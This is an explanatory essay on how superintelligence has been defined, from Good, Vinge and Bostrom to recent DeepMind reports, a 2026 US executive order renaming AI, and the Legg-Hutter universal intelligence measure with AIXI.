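# Intelligence far beyond the human level: what it means and whether it can be defined precisely

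## What people have called superintelligence

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive domains, including mathematics, engineering, planning and persuasion. People usually distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI roughly as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks. The idea began in speculative papers by mathematicians and philosophers. By 2026 the term had appeared in open letters, company strategy and an American executive order, though not always with the same meaning.

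Writers disagree about what superintelligence is, not just how to word the definition. Most define it by comparison with people. Some computer scientists prefer a mathematical measure of intelligence that makes no reference to humans. Others expect a mind so different in kind from ours that "more intelligent" would be the wrong description. Still others, including the physicist David Deutsch, think a mind could surpass human intelligence only by having more speed, more memory and better tools.

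### Good, Vinge and Bostrom

In a lecture on the dangers of AI, Wilks (2019) cites a 1951 warning by Alan Turing. Turing said that a machine that can think might think more intelligently than we do, and that even if people could still switch it off, the species would "feel greatly humbled". He did not explain in this warning what thinking more intelligently would mean.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition is very demanding because the machine must far surpass even the best person at every intellectual activity. That includes imagination, where Good thought people had the advantage; he gave machines the advantage in speed and accuracy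 for routine calculation, in a remark quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. But the definition compares the machine only with individuals, so a machine could outdo every chemist and every engineer alive and still fall short of a firm that employs ten thousand of them.

Good reasoned that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

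Good's passage reached many later readers through the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who quoted it at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. Vinge himself wrote more broadly of "entities with greater than human intelligence", dropping Good's requirement that they "far" surpass humans in "all" intellectual activities. He thought such intelligence might arise in computers, in large networks together with their users, in people with very close links to computers, or in people whose brains biologists had improved. He expected one of these to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and he called the event the Singularity because he thought our models of the future would stop working at that point.

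Vinge also made a distinction that others have repeatedly drawn since. By "weak superhumanity" he meant a mind like ours that runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a faster mind, but he conceded that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of living as a dog, would produce any human insight.

The word "superintelligence" is in common use today mostly because of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has defined it several times in slightly different terms. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields he had in mind included social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. He deliberately left open whether the intellect ran on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured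 brain tissue, and whether it was conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, he did not consider them intellects, and they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, he wrote, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". In *FAQ*, an answer posted to a mailing list in August of that year, Bostrom (1998) used "greatly outperforms" instead of "much smarter", which shifts the emphasis to the mind's performance.

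Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains the wording that most people now cite. As Wikipedia quotes it, a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program such as Fritz does not qualify, however well it plays, because it can do nothing else. The 1998 version referred to "the best human brains", but this one refers only to "humans", and Bostrom does not specify which humans or to whom the domains must be of interest. Wilks picks out a different formula in the same book, which compares superintelligence with the "best current human minds". Bostrom admits that this is still vague, but the word "current" stops the bar from rising if people later improve their own brains.

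The book also divides superintelligence into three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises them as speed (human thinking done faster), collective (many smaller intellects combined) and quality (thinking that humans cannot do in practice). A group of minds could therefore count as a superintelligence if it were organised well enough.

### The word in 2025 and 2026

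In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The preamble defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition but adds an ambiguity, because "all humans" may mean each person individually or everyone working together. A system could outperform every individual without outperforming everyone working together.

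Companies have used the term more loosely. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a letter in which he promised everyone "personal superintelligence", an assistant that would help its owners reach their goals and become who they want to be. He described the system's purpose but set no level of performance it had to reach.

The United States government has since given the term a meaning much further from Bostrom's. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Under section 3(a), in the full text printed by Hindustan Times, the new term covers exactly the technologies that US law already calls artificial intelligence. According to Mondaq, the statute defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can pursue objectives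 set by humans by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This definition requires no particular level of ability, so it includes spam filters and programs that recommend films.

Reporters noticed the conflict with the existing term while the change was still a proposal. Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026), an explainer for the magazine Defense One, called the phrase "an existing term of art", and Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) made the same complaint in its headline. The industry has accepted the new name to some extent. On the day of the order, the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), its voluntary commitments concern controls and audits for frontier models, the most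 capable systems that companies build today.

The order may still lead to a definition with more content. Section 3(b) gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to submit draft legislation defining "Super Intelligence" in a way that reflects the capabilities listed in section 1. Those capabilities are broad, such as systems that "amplify human ingenuity", and the section includes no comparison group or threshold. The 60 days ended on 28 November 2026, and press reports up to that weekend show no sign of a published proposal. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the order does not specify whether the proposal will be public, as lawyers at Arnold & Porter pointed out earlier that month. They also noted that only Congress can change the statutory definition.

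Trump was still pushing for the name. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*, he wrote on that Saturday that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. A Bloomberg report on the same post, The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), describes the legal obstacles to such a rule and mentions no proposed definition. For now, "Super Intelligence" in a US federal document means any AI, however capable, while philosophers and AI researchers mostly use "superintelligence" to mean something close to Bostrom's 2014 definition.

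### Four choices

Defining superintelligence by comparison with people requires specifying which people the system must beat, at which tasks, how to combine the results, and how large a lead counts as "far". The definitions above specify only some of these.

| Term and date | Which humans | Which tasks | How results combine | How large a lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (1965) | Any individual, however clever | All intellectual activities | Must win at every one | "Far" |
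| Greater-than-human intelligence (1993) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Any |
| Superintelligence (1998) | The best human brains | Practically every field | Must win at nearly every one | "Much smarter" |
| Superintelligence (2014) | "Humans" | Virtually all domains of interest | Must win at nearly every one | "Greatly" |
| Superintelligence (2025 statement) | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Must win at nearly every one | "Significantly" |
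| "Super Intelligence" (Executive Order 14434) | None | Any | Does not apply | None |

The comparison group can be the median person, the best individual, or a large organised group such as a company or a research field. "The best individual" can mean one exceptionally able person for every task, or the best person at each task, such as the world chess champion at chess and the best living mathematician at mathematics. The second standard is far harder to beat. The comparison also depends on which tools people can use. Vinge reckoned in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get the top mark on any written intelligence test, so a machine that beats an unaided expert may not beat the same expert with a computer.

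Nearly all definitions cover only cognitive tasks, and nearly all include the qualifier "practically" or "virtually". Some qualifier makes sense because a competent adult already plays noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) perfectly, so no intellect could do better. Yudkowsky's definition in *Superintelligent* allows for such cases by requiring a superintelligence, in every cognitive domain, either to beat all humans by a significant margin or to do as well as possible.

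How to combine results from different tasks gets the least attention, though it can decide whether a system counts as superintelligent. Suppose the best human scores 100 in each of mathematics, programming and negotiation, while one system scores 150, 150 and 90, and another scores 110 in all three. If a superintelligence has to beat the best human at every task, only the second system qualifies. On a plain average, the first system leads by 130 to 110. But if negotiation counts for 80% of the total and the other two tasks for 10% each, the first system drops to 102 and the second leads again. A rule of "nearly every task" avoids weights, but it depends on how tasks are counted. If mathematics is split into 20 branches, the first system fails at one task in 22 instead of one in three.

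Vinge required only that a machine have some lead over humans, while Good and Bostrom required a large lead but gave no figure. Yudkowsky distinguishes two grades above human level within a single domain. A "weakly superhuman" system beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time, while a "strongly superhuman" one beats all humans "by a significant margin". One could express the weaker grade as a win rate. The stronger grade needs a unit for the margin, and the natural unit depends on the task, such as games won out of a hundred, hours saved or errors avoided.

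### Scales, IQ and universal computers

Whether a lead can be "large" depends on the kind of scale. An ordinal scale gives only the order of things. From the finishing places in a race, for example, we know that the second runner beat the third, but not whether the gap was a second or an hour. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same everywhere, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise in temperature as the step from 20 to 30. The averages in the example of the two systems make sense only if ten points stand for the same amount at every level and on every task. If the scores were ordinal, a tester could stretch the top of the mathematics scale without changing anyone's rank, and the averages would change.

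An IQ is a rank within a population. Test designers give the test to a large sample of people, rank the raw marks within each age group, and then assign numbers so that the results follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. An IQ of 130 therefore means a better result than about 98 per cent of people of the same age. The procedure does not measure an amount of intelligence, so an IQ of 130 does not mean 30 per cent more intelligence than average. In a population of eight billion, the highest rank corresponds to an IQ of roughly 195, so nobody on Earth could rank high enough for an IQ of 300.

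A universal computer is a machine that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory. In 1936 Turing described the first one on paper, a machine that reads a description of another machine and imitates it step by step. Ordinary laptops and phones are universal in this sense, apart from their limited memory. A supercomputer is faster and can hold larger problems, but a phone with unlimited time and memory could compute everything a supercomputer can. Deutsch's argument against minds above the human level relies on this fact. The measures of intelligence that don't refer to humans also rely on it. In those measures, a problem counts as simple when a short program on a universal computer can generate it.

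## Superintelligence as far outperforming humans at nearly everything

Superintelligence can be defined by how far a mind outperforms people, without a theory of what intelligence is. "Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), argues that definitions should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. Such definitions don't require a system to think like a person or be conscious, because there is no agreed way to check for either, whereas testers can observe what it achieves.

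People are also the obvious yardstick because they are the only example we have of minds that can handle such a wide range of tasks, and much of the interest in superintelligence is in whether it could do their jobs, outwit them, or discover things they had missed. Even so, Bostrom offered his 2014 wording only "tentatively". *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes that word when it quotes his sentence, but most people leave it out.

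### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's three forms differ in where the advantage over humans comes from. A speed superintelligence thinks like a human mind, only faster. Bostrom thinks very large speed-ups are possible because a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. To a mind running even one million times faster than ours, one second would feel like about eleven and a half days. Bostrom suggests that such a mind might cope with a world that seemed almost frozen by having a tiny body or living in a virtual world.

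Wilks doubts that a faster mind is more intelligent. He argues that recognising patterns takes a large memory and an efficient way of searching it, and that engineers can always get more raw speed by running processors in parallel. If we judge a mind by its results, speed helps whenever there is a deadline. Otherwise, it helps only if more thinking leads to a better answer. In *Speed superintelligence*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pablo considers speeding up a "typical human mind". But a typical person with a thousand years to spare might never find a proof that the best living mathematician finds in a month. If so, a very fast typical mind would not be superintelligent at mathematics, and Vinge's worry about the fast dog would apply to humans too.

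A collective superintelligence does best on tasks that its members can divide up and do at the same time, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. *Superintelligence 5* compares a fast mind with a collective at finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. The guide infers that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can, because it can work through the parts one after another without holding meetings. One possible exception is that groups bring together different kinds of knowledge, though a single fast mind could also try several approaches in turn.

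Bostrom's last form, quality superintelligence, can do things people cannot, even if it is no better or faster at the things they can do. He compares this to the gap between humans and other animals, and between people who have a particular mental ability and people who lack it. Members of small, isolated hunter-gatherer bands also have skills far beyond those of other animals, so Bostrom argues that much of the difference must lie in the brain rather than in the knowledge accumulated by large societies. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, adds the condition that the mind must be at least as fast as a typical human one, which excludes a genius that needs a century for each thought. Quality is also the hardest of the three forms to quantify. Doubling a mind's speed or the number of its members has a clear meaning, but *Superintelligence 5* points out that there is no obvious way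 to double its quality.

Bostrom thinks the three forms of superintelligence have different "direct reach", because each is suited to different tasks, but the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually produce the others. A fast mind could spend what felt like centuries designing a better kind of mind, and a large collective could invent faster hardware. This assumes that enough time or enough members can make up for a lack of quality, which the example of the fast dog puts in doubt. Indirect reach also covers more than Bostrom needs it to, because if a mind gets credit for whatever it could eventually build, then people should get credit for any superintelligence they could eventually build.

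### Which humans the system must beat

Morris and colleagues use percentiles to specify which people a system must match or outperform. An "Emerging" system matches or slightly exceeds an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th, and an "Exceptional" one (originally "Virtuoso") the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms 100% of humans. The percentiles include only people with the relevant skill, so testers would compare a system's English prose with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

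The paper separates narrow systems from general ones. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is superhuman but narrow because it beats the world's top scientists at a single task. A general system at the same level would be an "Artificial Superintelligence". It might also outperform all humans by doing things that none of them can do. The paper's examples include decoding thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals.

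A system gets a general rating if it reaches the required level on "most" tasks. Morris and colleagues do not specify what share counts as most, but they expect it to be very high and probably less than 100%. They also set no minimum lead, so a system that narrowly beat the best human at almost everything would be at the top level. Bostrom's definition is stricter because it requires a system to exceed humans "greatly".

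Others have criticised both dimensions of the scheme. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected in 2025 that it treats generality as all or nothing, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports, and proposed five grades based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the 2023 levels, argues that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Such comparisons are hardest at the top. A sample of a thousand skilled people is enough to estimate the 99th percentile, but to show that a system beats 100% of humans, testers would have to find the best human. Ratings and world championships help them do this in chess, but nobody knows who the world's best negotiator is.

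All these levels compare a system with individuals. OpenAI's five-step ladder from 2024 instead included AI able to do the "work of an organization". Fortune (2024) contrasted the ladder with DeepMind's levels and asked where superintelligence fit on it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay arguing that nobody should build superintelligence, reserves the word for systems capable of intellectual feats that no human "or even collection of humans" can perform. As a minimum, it describes a great many AIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed and coordinating extremely well.

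*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026, since revised) gives the most specific standard. The report is by another Google DeepMind team but shares two authors, Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe, with "Levels of AGI". It informally defines a superintelligence as a system that, on virtually all tasks, reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. The system must do so in a tenth of the time or less. If "tens of thousands" means 30,000, the experts get 300,000 person-years for each problem, and the system gets at most one year.

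They chose such a high threshold partly to avoid having to define where one mind ends and another begins. Engineers can copy an AI exactly, including everything it has learned, so one superintelligence might consist of millions of copies working in parallel. The report estimates that effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software, is growing about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, people could run ten billion copies of an AI for every one they can run today, which is more than one for every person alive. It would be odd to compare such a system with a single human, and hard to say whether it was one individual or many.

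Genewein and colleagues compare the system with the best that a large group could achieve at each task, whether through a team of the ideal size or through one outstanding member. In a live conversation, the system would therefore have to beat the best human conversationalist. Bostrom used the same case in 1998 to argue against counting the scientific community as a superintelligence.

The paper offers these numbers as an illustration. It treats intelligence as a continuum, guided by the Legg-Hutter measure (an agent's average reward over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more), and requires only a large gap between AGI and superintelligence. It grants that a system at human-expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a lesser kind of superintelligence, since no human has ever been an expert radiologist, tax lawyer, translator and chemist all at once.

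The bar is higher for some tasks than for others. Thirty thousand people can check a huge body of code for errors far faster than thirty can, but they may be no better at having a single original idea. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, a commenter called PhilGoetz claimed, based on four lists of significant advances, that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. He blamed poor organisation, saying that science cannot absorb most of what its members produce. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries, and one, who worked on graphene, said that experiments in that field had gone from fairly simple to extremely difficult within a few years. PhilGoetz did not publish his analysis in the discussion, so the figure deserves caution. But if he is even roughly right, a group of tens of thousands is much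 easier to outperform in basic science than its size suggests. The requirement that the group be well coordinated makes it harder to outperform, because it removes whatever part of the problem is organisational.

### The moving baseline

People get better results with better tools, which complicates a definition that compares machines with people even if human brains have not improved. It is less clear whether they have. IQ scores rose over much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, but Wilks points out that there is no general agreement that human intelligence has increased.

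To be superintelligent, a system must do much better on nearly every task than the best that people can do. But if people may use any tool that exists, they can give the task to the system itself and copy out its answer. Their best result is then at least as good as the system's, so no system could outperform people at anything, however capable it was.

A definition that compares a superintelligence with humans must do more than forbid the humans to use that system. Genewein and colleagues point out that humans could in principle match a superintelligence on any task by building one themselves and giving it the task. If "what people can do" includes everything they could do with unlimited time, it includes the abilities of every machine they could ever build.

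Their definition rules out both routes. The 2010 date excludes the system itself and every other modern AI, while the limits on people and years prevent the group from building a superintelligence of its own. The second part assumes that tens of thousands of experts, starting with the technology of 2010, could not have built a superintelligence within ten years. This seems safe, since the actual AI industry had much better chips by the end of that period and still had not built one in 2026. But if the assumption were wrong, the human team could match the system on every task, and the definition would fail again.

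The most obvious problem with fixing the baseline at 2010 is that nobody can run the comparison. No tester can hire 30,000 experts for ten years and make them forget everything invented since then, so any verdict has to rest on estimates of what such a group would have achieved.

It is also unclear how to treat tasks that did not exist in 2010. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI recently translated a program of about 500,000 lines from the programming language Zig, which did not exist in 2010, into another, Rust, in under two weeks. If the human team gets the manuals and the software needed to run the program, it is using later technology. If it gets neither, the system wins because it is better equipped, which tells us little about its intelligence.

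A baseline fixed at one date also becomes outdated. Suppose a system built in 2035 could have beaten any organisation of 2010 at nearly everything, but companies in 2035 do just as well using more specialised AI tools. The system would meet the 2010 standard without giving its owner any special advantage over those companies. A fixed baseline is useful for measuring how far AI has progressed, but whether a system could overpower its competitors depends on how it compares with them and the tools they have at the time.

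"Levels of AGI" leans towards the second kind of comparison. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans in a test should have tools, including AI tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. For example, they would judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. The drawback is that a system can lose its rating just because people have acquired better tools.

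Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, which does not depend on a date. Under this definition, a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. Suppose that on some suitable scale the humans score 40 without the system, the system scores 100 alone, and together they score 110. The system far outperforms the humans, but it is not yet superintelligent in this sense because their help still raises the score.

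The paper gives two reasons for not using this definition. First, it sets a higher bar, perhaps much higher, since people might go on contributing to very powerful systems for a long time. Second, it could lead readers to think, wrongly, that people would no longer matter, when someone would still have to use the system to produce things that humans find worthwhile. The first reason is decisive only if one wants the lower bar. This definition is more useful than a comparison with 2010 for someone who wants to know when human thinking will stop making a difference to the results.

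### Corporations and humanity as a whole

Boeing can design an airliner, which no individual can do. If outperforming every individual at important tasks were enough to count as superintelligence, superintelligence would have existed for centuries. Whether existing groups qualify depends on the definition, and the reasons also vary.

| Definition | Does a large corporation qualify? | Does humanity as a whole? |
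|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's 1998 definition | No, because it is not an intellect | No, for the same reason |
| Bostrom's collective form (2014) | No, because it does not vastly outperform all current groups | No, because it cannot outperform itself |
| Morris and colleagues | No, because it is not an AI | No, for the same reason |
| *Keep the Future Human* | No, because it is a collection of humans | No, for the same reason |
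| Genewein and colleagues, 2010 baseline | No, because groups of this size are the standard to beat | Probably not |
| Genewein and colleagues, "human obsolescence" | No, because outside experts could still improve its work | Yes, unless the system must be artificial |

In his 2014 book, Bostrom counts a group as a superintelligence only if it vastly outperforms every current group and every other current thinking system across many very general domains. He ties this threshold to the early twenty-first century, and remarks that by the standards of the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, present-day humanity might already be approaching superintelligence. This creates a double standard, because a single AI has to greatly exceed "humans" while a group has to greatly exceed today's groups. An AI with exactly the abilities of a large research company might therefore be superintelligent when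 the company is not. If reaching some level of ability has dramatic consequences, they should presumably follow for an organisation as well as for a machine, unless some other property of machines, such as how easily they can be copied, explains the difference.

"Levels of AGI" excludes human groups without measuring them. Its table lists Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that distributes small jobs to a crowd of human workers, as general but "Non-AI", at Level 0. If a corporation were tested like any other system, it would outperform every individual at designing aircraft or running a supply chain. But at chess or answering a sudden question, it could do no better than hand the task to its most suitable employee, so it would at most match the best human. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, an American chain of shops. The company can respond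 only as fast as the employee who tries to stop the thief. Its greater intelligence went into the procedures and incentives that put the employee there, which may have taken months or years to work out. Whether a corporation fails the test of "most tasks" therefore depends on how many of the tasks must be done quickly.

Humanity as a whole comes closer to the 2010 standard of Genewein and colleagues. Eight billion people with the technology of 2026 can do many things in a year that 30,000 people with the technology of 2010 could not do in ten, such as manufacturing enormous numbers of advanced chips. But they would have to be ahead at virtually every task, and most of the extra people would contribute nothing to a task such as proving a hard theorem. More strangely, humanity passes the "human obsolescence" test, because adding a large group of humans to all of humanity changes nothing when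 they are already members. Under that test, humanity is not a superintelligence only because Genewein and colleagues are defining an artificial one.

### Learning quickly instead of doing everything

One response to these difficulties is to judge a system by how fast it learns new skills rather than by how many things it can already do. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, propose this in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They say a system has "superhuman adaptable intelligence" if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range.

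Goldfeder and colleagues deny that human intelligence is general. They argue that we think it is because we cannot see our own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, often regarded as the greatest chess player in history. Any good chess program beats him, and such a program is not very hard to write. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected to this kind of argument. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

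Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that no system with finite resources could be good at everything. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem in machine learning, which implies that no single algorithm works best on every problem. A system that spread a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks would also have almost none for each one. This is a good argument against demanding excellence at every computable task, but it is much weaker against Bostrom or Morris and colleagues, who require excellence only at tasks that matter to people. Those tasks have much in common, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when they share an underlying structure.

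They conclude that we should use different AIs to fold proteins and to fold laundry. This may be good engineering advice, but it makes little difference to the definition of superintelligence. They allow that a system may be broad because it sends each question to a specialised part of itself. Someone who judges systems only by their results would call that system general, however many specialists it contained.

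Their strongest point is that nobody can finish testing a system on an endless list of tasks, but a tester can always invent a new task and time how long the system takes to learn it. This also helps with the problem of languages like Zig, since a task that nobody had heard of in 2010 is a good test of learning. However, the change is smaller than it first appears, because "Levels of AGI" already includes learning new skills among the tasks that a general system should master.

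The proposal also keeps most of the difficulties of the definitions it is meant to replace. A system must still "exceed humans", but the proposal does not specify which humans, how many, or with what tools. It limits tasks outside the human range to those that have "utility", and leaves it to others to decide what utility is. Learning speeds also have to be combined across tasks, just as scores do. If one system learns chess in an hour and contract law in a year, while another takes a month to learn each, which one adapts faster depends on how much weight each task gets.

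A measure of learning speed also has to account for what the learner already knows. Someone who speaks Spanish and Italian will pick up Portuguese quickly, but may not be good at learning languages in general. Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal most resembles a 2019 definition by the AI researcher François Chollet, but his measure includes prior knowledge and experience, while theirs includes only the time taken. Under their measure, a system that had already read every textbook on a subject would appear to learn it almost at once.

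## Measures of intelligence that make no reference to humans

Nearly twenty years before Goldfeder and colleagues, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a measure that leaves humans out and uses a formula to weight the tasks. *Universal Intelligence* condenses many definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into one: intelligence is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It then expresses each part of that definition mathematically. Legg and Hutter argued that an IQ would be unsuitable because it ranks a person within a group. Some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and new technology would keep changing the group.

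### Building the measure

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, a dog or a person pressing buttons. The environment is whatever the agent deals with, from a game to a whole world. They take turns, with the environment sending an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well things are going, and the agent responding with an action. Rewards work as they do in animal training, where a trainer who can't explain the goal to a dog gives it a treat when it succeeds. In Legg and Hutter's example, someone tosses two coins and a player guesses how many will land heads. The guess is the action, the coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one. If they are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

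Which of two agents is more successful can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 in each, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. To avoid choosing a cut-off, Legg and Hutter consider only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment determines how much early and late rewards count. They measure the success of agent π in environment μ by V(π, μ), the total reward the agent can expect there, which always lies between 0 and 1.

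Legg and Hutter use "a wide range of environments" to mean every environment that a computer could simulate, including random ones if a computer can calculate the odds. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter chose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, when an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, but its next value is 58. We think 10 is the right answer because it follows from a simpler rule. Legg and Hutter wanted agents that reason this way to do better on average, so they gave simpler environments more weight.

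They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates something on a chosen universal computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it. The record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a very high K, because no program much shorter than the record itself will reproduce it. Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2^(−K). The agent's score, Υ (the Greek capital upsilon), is then:

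Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

In words, take every computable environment, multiply the reward the agent can expect there by the environment's weight, and add up the results.

For simple agents, the formula gives a sensible ranking. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because chess is only one environment among infinitely many. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards does better, and learners that remember more or plan further ahead do better still. But a simple environment can still be hard. A short program can pick two 300-digit prime numbers at random, show the agent their product, and reward it only for finding them. As far as anyone knows, no ordinary computer could do this in a reasonable time.

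Legg and Hutter's formula provides a scale for superintelligence but does not mark the human level on it. They did not know where people would fall on the scale. They suspected that a human might not score very highly compared with some machine-learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses.

### AIXI and the end of the scale

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, and initially assigns simpler hypotheses higher probabilities. After each observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so hypotheses that predicted something else become less likely. It then considers every possible course of future actions and responses and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It explores only when it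 expects the information to increase its later reward.

With AIXI as the upper limit, "far beyond human" becomes a position on a scale. People would be somewhere on the scale, and a superintelligence would be well above them. Genewein and colleagues stress that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. A specialised program may beat it on a particular task, but no agent has a higher weighted average reward across all environments. Even AIXI cannot reach the maximum score, because some environments give no reward whatever the agent does.

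Legg and Hutter both co-wrote that 2026 report, but it uses their measure only as a guide and describes this use as "not literal". Nobody has calculated Υ for a group of 30,000 experts. Besides the idea of a continuum, the report takes from the theory the idea of an upper limit that increasingly capable systems could approach but never reach. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build a modern engine.

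They also warn against comparing AIXI with a trained language model. AIXI is a method of learning that starts with no experience, so a fair comparison would first give it the model's training data. The measure can also hide unevenness, since a system's overall score may rise smoothly with more computing power while the system remains stronger than people at some tasks and weaker at others.

This is a reasonable way to use the theory, but it supports only modest conclusions. We can know that the line has an end without knowing how far people are from it, or whether a system that moved along it would get much better at anything people want done.

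### Choosing the reference machine

The score depends on which universal computer is used to measure simplicity. Any universal computer can run programs written for another if it has a translator, so changing the reference machine changes K by at most the length of a translator. Legg and Hutter therefore describe K as nearly independent of the machine. But small changes in K can still change the weights greatly. A ten-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

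Suppose there are only two environments. One rewards an agent for continuing number patterns, and the other for finding its way out of mazes. On a reference machine with built-in commands for arithmetic, the pattern environment has a K of 2 and the maze environment a K of 5, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. On a machine with built-in commands for moving around a grid, the two environments swap K values and weights.

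| Agent | Reward for patterns | Reward for mazes | Score on the arithmetic machine | Score on the grid machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern specialist | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.053 |
| Maze specialist | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.053 | 0.228 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.169 | 0.169 |

The pattern specialist's score on the arithmetic machine, for example, is 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/32, or about 0.228. On the grid machine, the two specialists swap ranks, although their abilities are the same. The generalist comes second on both machines, but it would come first on both if it earned at least 0.82 in each environment. An agent with a broad lead can therefore stay ahead when the machine changes, while a specialist may not.

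Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the effect can be large. They start with any computable policy, even one that always does nothing, and construct a reference machine that gives a very high weight to one particular environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but if the agent ever departs from it, the reward is zero for ever, an outcome Leike and Hutter call "hell".

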